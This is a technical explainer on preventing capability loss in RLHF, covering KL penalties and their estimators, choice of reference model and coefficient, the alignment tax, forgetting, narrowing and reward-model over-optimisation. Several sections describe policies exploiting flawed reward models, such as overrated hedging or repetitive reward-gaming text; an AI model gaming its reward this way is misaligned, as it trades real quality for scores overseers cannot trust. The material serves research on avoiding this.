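# Preventing capability loss in RLHF: KL penalties, pretraining data, regression tests and red-teaming

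## What RLHF can cost a model, and the four safeguards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model until its responses score well with the second model. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and Anthropic used it to train its early assistant. RLHF can also make a model worse at things it did well before, such as translating or answering questions about a passage, or make it give the same answer every time where it once gave several. Developers have four main safeguards against this: they use KL penalties and pretraining data during training, and regression tests and red-teaming afterwards to look for damage.

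### The training pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account of the RLHF pipeline. It describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of internet text. This stage uses almost all the computation. GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The reinforcement learning run that produced the largest InstructGPT model took 60, less than 2% as much, but it changed the model's behaviour thoroughly.

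Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good responses and trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses on roughly 13,000 prompts.

The contractors then ranked four to nine model responses to each prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model. A reward model gives each response a score, and training fits the scores so that the difference between two of them is the log odds that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. A one-point lead therefore means a 73% chance of being preferred. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on contractors whose rankings were not used in training, the models predicted the preferred response 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the models had little room to improve.

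In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Nobody supplies a correct answer, so the model learns only from the score.

Researchers call the model in training the policy. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response, and training changes these probabilities. Developers measure how far the policy has drifted by comparing it with a reference model, a frozen earlier copy, usually the one from SFT. Responses sampled from the policy itself are called on-policy data, which excludes the fixed set of examples the contractors wrote.

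Many newer reasoning models go through a variant of RLHF called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert describes RLVR as the same loop, except that the reward comes from a checker, such as a unit test for code, instead of a reward model.

### KL divergence

Developers who want to limit drift need a number for it, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

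KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of how much more likely each outcome is under P than under Q, on a logarithmic scale. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural, and it is zero if the distributions are identical.

Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Then

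KL(policy‖reference) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

Swap the two distributions and the answer changes:

KL(reference‖policy) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

The gap widens as B gets rarer. If the policy gives B a probability of 0.01, KL(policy‖reference) is 0.637 nats and KL(reference‖policy) is 1.614 nats. If B disappears completely, KL(policy‖reference) rises only to ln 2, or 0.693 nats, while KL(reference‖policy) goes to infinity.

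RLHF measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model with KL(policy‖reference). The training objective multiplies this divergence by a coefficient, β, and subtracts the result from the reward, so a larger β penalizes drift more heavily. According to Lambert, this form penalizes the policy for putting probability where the reference model would not. Suppose the reference model gave an odd response a one-in-a-million chance and the policy now gives it half the time. The divergence is about 6.2 nats. If the reference model instead split evenly between two good answers and the policy dropped one, the divergence would be only 0.693 nats. The penalty is therefore strict about text that the reference model would hardly ever write, and rather lenient about good answers that the policy has stopped giving.

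### Forgetting, over-optimisation and narrowing

"Capability loss" means any drop in what a model can do after training, whatever the cause. Three causes matter here, and fixing one may not fix the others.

Forgetting is a loss of ability on tasks that the new training does not exercise. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked it while training OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. They used rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a simpler alternative to PPO. In each round, the model wrote several responses to each prompt and was then fine-tuned on the ones that the reward model scored highest. The prompts came from a dataset about being helpful and harmless. As the reward rose, scores on French-to-English translation and reading comprehension kept dropping, while scores on common-sense question answering improved for a while and then fell.

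Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also causes capability loss, and can cause more of it than reinforcement learning. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the share of non-food queries that Qwen3-8B acknowledged fell from 99.6% to 10.7% after supervised training on nutrition questions. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning and found that SFT caused more forgetting across its tasks and models. Some of the loss that a team notices after RLHF may therefore date from the SFT stage, and comparing the RLHF model with the SFT model will not reveal that part.

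Averaging scores across benchmarks can also hide forgetting. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a typical definition of forgetting, the reference model's average score on a set of general benchmarks minus the trained model's average. Under this definition, a model that gains ten points in arithmetic and loses ten in translation has a forgetting score of zero.

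Over-optimisation comes instead from the reward model, which only estimates what people prefer. Enough training against that estimate will produce responses that it overrates, so the score keeps rising while real quality falls. A mild example is InstructGPT's reply to a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. It answered that "there is no way to accurately predict what will happen", listed some factors, and said only at the end that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their own instructions were partly responsible. They had told contractors to reward epistemic humility, so the contractors may have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model may have learned that preference. They did not test this explanation. The reply also doesn't show a lost ability, since GPT-3, without any helpful prompting, had answered that pumpkins are strong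 magnets. But it does illustrate how a flaw in the reward can reach the model, even when training includes both a KL penalty and pretraining data, as it did for this version of InstructGPT.

The third kind of loss is narrowing, in which a model's answers become less varied or its confidence stops matching how often it is right. In *The Alignment Tax*, independent researcher Liu (2026) drew ten samples for each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers from an RLHF-trained model meant the same thing. In Liu's comparison on Qwen3-14B, the share was 1.0% for the pretrained model and 28.5% for the aligned one.

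Ten identical answers are a problem only if the answer is wrong. Disagreement between samples is a common warning sign that a model is guessing, and identical answers remove that sign. Liu found that methods relying on disagreement did no better than chance on the affected questions. The size of the effect varies greatly between models. The corresponding share was 5.5% for LLaMA-3.2-3B and only 1.0% for Mistral-7B.

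Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, can get worse even in a model family whose answers stay varied. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, one after SFT, and one after SFT and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

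The mathematics of the KL penalty gives a reason to expect narrowing. Lambert derives the policy that maximises reward minus the penalty. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Two responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, but when rewards differ, the ratio changes exponentially with the difference. If two responses start out equally likely and one scores 0.2 higher, a β of 0.05 makes it about 55 times as likely as the other. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) goes further and, citing earlier work, describes the collapse of diversity as a built-in feature of this kind of training. That seems too strong where rewards are equal, but reward models seldom give two different texts exactly the same score.

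A model's answers can also become less varied when a checker replaces the reward model. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning with checkable answers reduced variety on average across all questions, and reduced it more on questions the model had not yet solved, where a wider search would help most.

These differences limit what each remedy can do. Adding more pretraining text to the updates gives a model practice in old skills but doesn't correct a reward model that overrates hedging. A better reward model doesn't give the model practice in translation. A benchmark that grades only one answer per question can show no change even if ten answers sampled for the same question have become more alike.

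### The alignment tax

Alignment researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the capability a model loses when it is trained to behave as people want. The blog post *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, with the idea and the researcher Paul Christiano with spreading it. In its older sense, the term covers any added burden of making a system safe, including delay and expense.

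Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, measured this tax on language models by testing whether making a model helpful, honest and harmless lowered its performance elsewhere. They steered the models without RLHF, using either a prompt or context distillation, which trains a model to act as though the prompt were present. Small models lost some of their coding ability, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters gained, so the tax could apparently be negative.

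A year later Ouyang and colleagues applied the term to RLHF, after InstructGPT had scored below GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. They worried that if the aligned model is weaker, developers and customers who care about the lost skill have a reason to use the unaligned one, and may never adopt a technique with a high alignment tax.

Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT team, explains the argument more fully in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He separates lost performance from the cost of development and from the time that alignment adds before release. For GPT-3, the whole alignment pipeline took about nine months. He suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computation an aligned model needs to regain its pre-alignment score. If it must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. He thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive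 market, since customers can switch suppliers easily. A monopolist would face some of the same pressure, because a weaker model is worth less to its customers.

Leike also points out a large gain that benchmarks don't measure. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to pretrained models of similar size, which are hard to use because they haven't been trained to help. A loss on reading comprehension has to be weighed against this gain, though it still matters to customers who need reading comprehension.

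The term "alignment tax" has since been used more loosely, so figures reported under it are often not comparable. Lin and colleagues measure the tax relative to the SFT model and treat it as forgetting. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) measures it relative to the pretrained model. If a model loses five points in SFT and one more in reinforcement learning, its alignment tax is one point by the first method and six by the second. Liu uses the same term for narrowing.

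### Four safeguards

InstructGPT's training objective contains two of the safeguards as terms in a sum. In simplified form, training maximises

reward − β · (drift from the reference model) + γ · (log-probability of pretraining text).

The β term is the KL penalty. The γ term rewards the policy, with weight γ, for still predicting ordinary internet text well. Regression tests and red-teaming are not in the formula, because they are run on a trained model.

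| Safeguard | When it acts | Loss it addresses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | During reinforcement learning | Mainly over-optimisation; some forgetting | A second model in memory |
| Pretraining data in the updates | During reinforcement learning | Forgetting | Pretraining text and extra computation |
| Regression tests | After training, on each new version | Forgetting on the skills tested; narrowing, if the tests draw several answers per question | Test items and the old version's results |
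| Red-teaming | After training, usually before release | Failures for which nobody wrote a test, including those of over-optimisation | Testers, human or automated |

The KL penalty and the pretraining data prevent capability loss by changing the model that training produces, while regression tests and red-teaming only reveal the loss. To act on what the tests reveal, a team has to retrain the model with other settings, go back to an earlier version or call off the release. If it has no time left to do any of these, it gains little from the tests beyond knowing what it is about to ship.

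Preventing capability loss still depends on detecting it, because β and γ have no known correct values and a developer can choose them only by watching how scores change. Ouyang and colleagues tested their settings of γ on two reading benchmarks, so they had direct evidence about those two skills and much less about everything else GPT-3 could do.

Some developers now train without the KL penalty. Lambert reports that the 2026 training recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large open-weight models, leave it out. He argues that checkers are much harder to over-optimise than reward models, which removes much of the original reason for a penalty. But forgetting and narrowing can happen even when the reward is sound, so a team that drops the penalty has to rely more on its tests to find them.

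## Setting the KL penalty: reference model, coefficient and estimator

To use a KL penalty, a team must choose a reference model, decide how heavily to penalize drift from it, and estimate that drift from samples. The way the estimate is coded matters, because one plausible implementation leaves the model with no penalty.

### The objective and its optimum

The earliest RLHF experiments on language models already used a KL penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. Their objective, which InstructGPT and many later systems kept, was to maximise

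J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖ρ).

Here π is the policy, ρ is the reference model, r(y) is the reward for response y, and E is the average over responses the policy generates.

They gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's responses varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In the story tasks, the researchers asked people to judge only the style of a continuation, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

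To see why the optimum is the reference model reweighted by exp(reward/β), define

π\*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · ln(π\*(y)/ρ(y)) + β · ln Z.

Put this into J and the reference model's probabilities cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π\*).

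Z doesn't depend on the policy, so J is largest when the remaining divergence is at its minimum of zero, which happens only when π equals π\*.

For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model assigns them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the probabilities by 1, e and e², which gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37. Dividing each product by their sum, 1.75, gives the optimal policy's probabilities.

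| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.912 | 1.91 | 2.5 |

Cutting β from 1 to 0.25 more than doubles the average reward and multiplies the drift by ten. This is an improvement if C really is the best answer. But if the reward model overrates C, about a fifth of the responses are bad at β = 1 and more than nine in ten are bad at β = 0.25.

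Real training stops short of this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for a small model with a known reward function, and found that their policy was still well below it after training on two million continuations. Longer training closed most of the gap. In a run of ordinary length, the drift therefore depends on how long and how fast the model trains, as well as on β.

### Which model to use as the reference

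The reference model is usually the SFT model that reinforcement learning starts from, so the KL divergence is zero at the first step and the penalty applies only to changes made by reinforcement learning.

The reference can also be a pretrained model. Ziegler and colleagues skipped SFT in most of their summarisation runs, so they measured drift from GPT-2 itself. For the story tasks, they first fine-tuned GPT-2 on books and used the result as the reference. If the policy has already gone through SFT, its divergence from a pretrained reference starts above zero, and the penalty pulls the policy back towards ordinary internet text and towards habits that SFT had removed.

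The formula for π\* multiplies the probabilities of whichever reference model a team picks, so an answer that the reference almost never gives starts at a disadvantage. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that teams give this too little attention. To save computation, many developers distil a large model by training a smaller one to imitate it, then run preference training on the small model with that same small model as the reference. Distillation keeps common behaviours and tends to lose rare ones. If a lost behaviour is desirable, the policy seldom produces it and so is seldom rewarded for it. When the policy does begin to produce it, the penalty is large, and Cha and Cho point out that it grows without limit as the reference probability approaches zero.

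We can also use the formula to calculate how large the obstacle is at ordinary settings. Suppose the reference gives a good answer one time in a million and a mediocre answer the rest of the time. For the optimal policy to give both equally often, the good answer's reward must exceed the mediocre one's by β · ln(1,000,000), or 13.8β. That is 13.8 points at β = 1 but only 0.28 points at β = 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT. When β is small, the penalty is a minor obstacle, and the shortage of samples is a larger one. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 256,000 responses, so a one-in-a-million answer would probably never have appeared among them.

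Cha and Cho first tested the argument on a toy problem. The "true" distribution had eight clusters of points, and the reward favoured one of them. One reference model covered six clusters, and a distilled one covered three or four. Over 20 random seeds, aligning the broader model before distilling it gave higher rewards and steadier results than distilling first. This held for PPO, DPO and GRPO, a relative of PPO often used to train reasoning models. Training the distilled model for longer did not close the gap.

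They then repeated the comparison on small language models from the SmolLM2 family, using a 360-million-parameter model as the broader reference and a 135-million-parameter model as the distilled one. Aligning first again gave higher rewards. However, the two references differed in size as well as coverage, so the smaller one may have had less capacity to learn. The reward was also higher for sentences to which another model assigned high probability, which makes this a poor test of rare behaviours. The result is a reason to align before distilling, but weaker evidence of why that order works better.

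A team can also replace the reference model during training. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe one such method, TR-DPO, which was designed to reduce over-optimisation and makes the current policy the new reference at regular intervals. They object that a fixed schedule can allow more drift than the improvement requires.

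In the three-answer example, suppose a team trains to the optimum at β = 1, makes the result the new reference, and repeats this for four rounds in total. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r) again, so the final policy is proportional to ρ(y) · exp(4r(y)). This is the optimum for a single round at β = 0.25, which is 2.5 nats from the original model. But no round ends more than about 0.28 nats from its own reference, so a KL curve that restarts at each reset stays low. A team that resets the reference should also keep the original model and log the divergence from both the original and the current reference.

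### Adjusting β during training

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β to reach it. The update has two steps:

error = (KL − target) / target, cut off at −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

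Suppose the target is 6 nats, β is 0.10, and the policy has drifted to 9 nats. The error is 0.5, which the cut-off reduces to 0.2, so β rises to 0.10 · 1.02 = 0.102. At 6.3 nats, the error would be 0.05 and β would rise only to 0.1005. Each update changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. Ziegler and colleagues set the target at 6 nats for vividly descriptive stories and 10 nats for cheerful ones.

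An adaptive controller reacts only after the policy has drifted, and its correction can damage the run. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run with an adaptive controller and a starting β of 0.05 in which the reward began to fall midway through training. The policy had moved so far from its starting point that the penalty outweighed the reward. PPO without any penalty reached a higher reward, but with a much larger divergence.

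Later controllers use more information. *Pixelis* (2026), a method for training models to reason about images, adjusts β with a PID controller, which responds to the current error, the accumulated error, and how quickly the error is changing. The target is a KL divergence of 0.15 nats per token, within a range of 0.10 to 0.20, and β can move anywhere between 0.001 and 100.

KL targets per token and per response differ by a factor of the response length. The story continuations in the GPT-2 experiments had 24 tokens, so a target of 10 nats per response was about 0.42 nats per token. The *Pixelis* target of 0.15 nats per token adds up to 75 nats over a 500-token response. A team that copies a target from a paper needs to copy its unit and consider the length of its own responses.

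According to Lambert, most developers who still use a penalty have gone back to a small, fixed β. TRL, a widely used open-source RLHF library, once included an adaptive controller, but its developers deleted it in a rewrite. Open Instruct, another open-source codebase, uses a fixed β of 0.05. Even Ziegler and colleagues fixed β for summarisation, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

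### Finding a fixed value

Teams usually choose a fixed β by training with several values and comparing the results. When OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, human ratings were highest at a β of about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor with no KL penalty or with a β of 2. These runs already included pretraining data, so adding that data did not make the KL penalty unnecessary.

Lin and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA-3B with PPO at several values of β. Between 0.3 and 0.05, a smaller β led to a higher final reward, as the formula predicts. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before reaching its best reward and ended up worse than the model trained at 0.05. They saw this pattern across more than 20 runs.

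The formula for π\* doesn't predict such a threshold. It describes the policy that training would reach if every update worked perfectly, but a real run can break down before then. Lin and colleagues also found that PPO became unstable when the batch was too small (128 responses) or too large (2,048). They settled on 512 responses and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Their limit of 0.05 is therefore specific to their model, reward and training settings, and InstructGPT trained successfully at 0.02.

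A sweep also needs a better measure of success than the reward. Within the stable range, the lowest β will nearly always give the highest reward, because the penalty holds the reward back. OpenAI avoided this problem by using human ratings. Lin and colleagues reported benchmark scores alongside the reward, so readers can see how much benchmark performance was lost for a higher reward.

### Why β does not transfer between rewards

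The optimal policy depends on the reward only through r(y)/β, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. If the three answers in the example score 0, 10 and 20 instead of 0, 1 and 2, their ranking stays the same, but the optimal policy at β = 1 gives answer C more than 99.9% of the time instead of 21%. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

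A KL coefficient β of 0.02 can't be called weak, or 0.1 strong, without knowing the scale of the rewards. Reward models differ in scale for reasons unrelated to their quality, and a checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one has yet another scale. One remedy is to standardise the rewards, as Ziegler and colleagues did by shifting and scaling their reward model so that its scores on the reference model's responses had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This makes values of β more comparable, but it fixes only the typical spread of scores. Two standardised reward models can still differ in how highly they score the few most unusual responses, and training pushes the model towards those responses.

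Sometimes the scale of the reward is unknown. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a model using a reward derived from a teacher model. The reward for each token is the change that reinforcement learning made to the teacher's log-probability for that token. By the formula above, this change equals the teacher's original reward divided by its β, plus a constant. Neither the original reward nor β can be recovered from the finished teacher, so one fixed KL coefficient can't suit every pair of models. The method adjusts the coefficient during training, according to whether the reward is positive or negative.

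When β is small, real training stops far from the optimum. At β = 0.02, a one-point lead in reward, which reflects only a moderate human preference, multiplies a response's relative probability by e⁵⁰, or about 5 · 10²¹. A policy that reached this optimum would almost always give the top-scoring response to each prompt. InstructGPT did not behave like that, presumably because its training ended long before it reached the optimum.

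DPO has no separate penalty term. Lee and colleagues explain that its loss compares how much training has raised the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses relative to the reference model, and multiplies the difference by β.

### Estimating the divergence

The exact KL divergence between two language models is infeasible to calculate because it sums over every possible response. Training code instead estimates it from responses the policy has just generated. For each token, the code looks up the probability p under the policy and the probability q under the reference model.

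Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, compare three common estimators. John Schulman, who led the development of PPO, described them in an informal note, and practitioners call them k1, k2 and k3:

k1 = ln(p/q)

k2 = ½ · (ln(p/q))²

k3 = ln(p/q) + q/p − 1

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reference gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6.

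| Sampled token | p | q | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.223 | 0.0249 | 0.0231 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.182 | 0.0166 | 0.0177 |
| Average over the policy's samples | | | 0.0204 | 0.0208 | 0.0204 |

The true divergence is 0.0204 nats. Both k1 and k3 average to this value, so they are unbiased, while k2 averages slightly too high here. But k1 varies between 0.223 and −0.182 depending on which token is sampled, even though a divergence cannot be negative. The extra term in k3, q/p − 1, averages to zero and cancels most of this variation.

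In simulations by Tang and Munos, k2 and k3 were more accurate than k1 when there were few samples. With many samples, k2 stopped improving because of its bias. Overall, k3 had the smallest error.

Even so, k3 can be very large on a token that the policy has almost stopped using. If the policy gives the token a probability of 0.001 and the reference model gives it 0.4, k3 is about 393. The policy samples such a token only about once in a thousand times, but a single occurrence can dominate the average for a batch.

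A method that takes more compute avoids much of the noise. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) calculates the divergence at each position from all possible next tokens, not just the one the policy sampled. In the two-token example, this gives 0.0204 every time. Estimates for longer text are still somewhat noisy because the preceding tokens are sampled at random. The method also needs the full next-token distributions of both models.

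### Penalty in the reward or penalty in the loss

Training code can apply the KL estimate in two places. The older method, which Ziegler and colleagues used, subtracts β · k1 from the reward. The algorithm treats the result as a plain number and makes responses with higher values more likely. On average, this changes the policy in the right direction.

The other method adds β times the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and computes the gradient by automatic differentiation. Tang and Munos show that this gradient is generally biased, even when the estimate of the divergence is unbiased.

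The KL divergence is the average of ln(p/q) over responses sampled from the policy. Changing the policy therefore changes both ln(p/q) for each response and how often each response appears. The samples are fixed when the code differentiates the estimate, so the gradient includes only the effect of the change in ln(p/q).

For a case with two tokens, the table below shows the slope of the penalty under each estimator, which is how fast the penalty rises as the policy's probability for the first token increases. A steeper slope means a stronger pull back towards the reference.

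| Policy's probability for the first token | Reference's probability | Correct slope | k1 in the loss | k2 in the loss | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.405 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0 | 6.91 | 2.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.4 | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 | 59.6 |

With k1 in the loss, the average slope is always zero. Raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of the other, and the two effects on k1 cancel exactly. The code runs and logs a plausible divergence, but the penalty adds only random noise to the updates. When Tang and Munos trained on this penalty alone in one simulation, the divergence rose instead of falling.

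The squared estimator, k2, gives a slightly wrong value for the divergence but exactly the right gradient. The value of k3 is right on average, but its gradient is that of KL(reference‖policy), the divergence in the opposite direction. This hardly matters when the policy is close to the reference model (first row). Further away, k3 penalizes the policy too little for writing text that the reference would hardly ever write (second row) and very heavily for nearly dropping an answer (third row).

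Using k3 in the loss alongside a reward therefore leads to a different optimum. In the three-answer example at β = 1, training would end near 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44 instead of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. At β = 0.25, answer A would keep about 9% of the probability instead of 0.4%. Some teams might prefer a penalty that preserves more of the old answers, but they should choose it deliberately, and a β tuned for one KL direction will not necessarily suit the other.

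There are several ways to get the intended penalty:

- Put k1 in the reward and don't differentiate through it.
- Put k2 in the loss.
- Multiply k3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the policy sampled it, and differentiate the product. The ratio equals 1 at the moment of sampling, so it doesn't alter the estimate, but its gradient supplies the missing effect. In the first row of the table, it raises the slope from 0.400 to the correct 0.405.

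Each token in a response influences those that come after it, so an unusual opening word may add little to the divergence but lead the policy into a passage that the reference model would never write. Code that calculates a separate loss for each token misses this effect, even if it handles every token correctly. Tang and Munos recommend weighting the update for each token by the sum of ln(p/q) from that token to the end of the response. A penalty in the reward can do this automatically, since reinforcement learning already credits each token with the rewards that follow it.

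Tang and Munos think these mistakes may affect several open-source projects, including TRL and Open Instruct, and the published pseudocode for GRPO. They found that the correct gradient makes a significant difference when the divergence is large. A team may never notice the error in a run that stays close to its reference. A short test is worth running before tuning β, with the reward set to zero and the policy starting some distance from the reference. If the penalty works, the divergence should fall.

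### What to watch during training

Most problems with the penalty show up in the KL curve, the average response length, or the reward. In a healthy run, the reward climbs while the KL divergence rises and then levels off or fluctuates. Lambert shows this pattern in a GRPO run on the open model OLMo-2-7B over about a million responses. That run had no KL penalty, so a steady KL curve doesn't prove that a penalty is working.

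According to Lambert, a very large divergence usually means a bug or a broken model. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), which trains a model to write in several styles, reports discarding any run that ended above 20 nats, because high divergences had gone with repetitive text that exploited the reward. A suitable cut-off depends on the length of the text, since 20 nats is a lot for a single sentence but may be unremarkable for a page.

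Other shapes of the KL curve point to different faults. If the divergence stays near zero and the reward barely moves, β may be too large for the scale of the rewards, or the learning rate may be too low. If the average of k1 stays below zero over many batches, the responses can't be coming from the distribution that the code is scoring. For example, the code may generate responses at one temperature, which controls how random they are, and score them at another.

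A sudden drop in response length is a warning sign of collapse. When Lin and colleagues' PPO runs failed, the models began to refuse prompts or stop mid-sentence, so the average length fell. The researchers also found the problem by reading a few random responses from each iteration. Shorter responses can lower the total KL divergence because fewer tokens contribute to it, so the KL curve may seem to improve just as the model breaks. Plotting the divergence per token as well helps to distinguish a real fall in divergence from the effect of shorter responses.

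A sudden drop in reward was another sign of collapse in those runs. The loss of the critic, the network that PPO uses to predict future rewards, rose sharply before or during the collapse. A slower decline in reward, especially with an adaptive controller, suggests that the penalty has grown too large. The raw reward and the penalty should be plotted separately to help distinguish the two cases, because a collapsing run may need a larger β and an over-penalised run a smaller one.

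More training doesn't restore a collapsed model. Lin and colleagues returned to the version saved three iterations before the failure, reset the critic, and trained the critic for one iteration before updating the policy again. The model then reached a much higher reward, but it usually collapsed again within 10 to 20 iterations.

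## What the KL penalty protects and what it does not

A correctly implemented KL penalty with a sensible β keeps the policy close to its reference model. This helps limit over-optimisation, because a reward model is most likely to score text incorrectly when the text is unlike its training data. The penalty does much less to prevent forgetting, and it does little to keep answers varied at the β values developers usually choose.

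### How quality rises and falls with drift

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how real quality changes as a policy drifts from its starting point. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model and used the gold model's score to measure true quality.

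The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues found a formula for each of two ways of optimising. Write d for the square root of KL(policy‖initial policy), and a and b for constants fitted to the data:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

Best-of-n sampling does not change the model's weights. It draws n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The resulting KL divergence from the original model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 responses and 10.0 nats for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-n reward using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with an experiment at 60,000.

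The formulas use the square root of KL because KL behaves roughly like a squared distance, so moving twice as far multiplies KL by about four. The table uses the reinforcement learning formula with illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.4.

| KL from the initial policy (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 1.79 |
| 80 | 8.94 | 1.11 |
| 150 | 12.25 | −0.03 |

The gain peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 nats. A run that stops at 5 nats gets 85% of the peak gain, and one that continues to 80 nats ends with 62%. At 150 nats, the policy is slightly worse than the model it started from.

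The peak moves with the quality of the reward model. In the reinforcement learning runs, larger reward models had a smaller b and almost the same a. Cutting b from 0.4 to 0.35 in the example moves the peak from 20 nats to 41, so a divergence that is safe with one reward model may be far too large with another. Policy size mattered less, and a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller one.

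More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data. A team therefore can't use their formulas to predict how far another 10,000 comparisons would move the peak.

### The penalty as early stopping

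Gao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of nearly all their reinforcement learning runs. When they varied it, the penalty did not change the gold score at a given divergence. It only made the gold score level off earlier, which they compare to stopping training early. At the same divergence, the penalty also raised the policy's score from the smaller reward model with no measurable gain in the gold score, so it widened the gap between apparent and real quality.

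If this holds generally, a team could get the same quality with no penalty by saving the policy at intervals and choosing the version that people rate highest. InstructGPT's poor human ratings at a β of zero are compatible with this, since the unpenalised run may have gone past its peak. The penalty is still convenient, because the team has more time to find the peak when a run settles near it than when a run passes through it.

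The result calls for caution because Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings, and they warn that the finding on the penalty could be particularly sensitive to them. Their gold model also labelled every pair consistently, whereas human labellers often disagree. PPO already limits how far each update moves from a recent version of the policy, which also slows drift from the initial policy. This built-in limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and the researchers don't know why.

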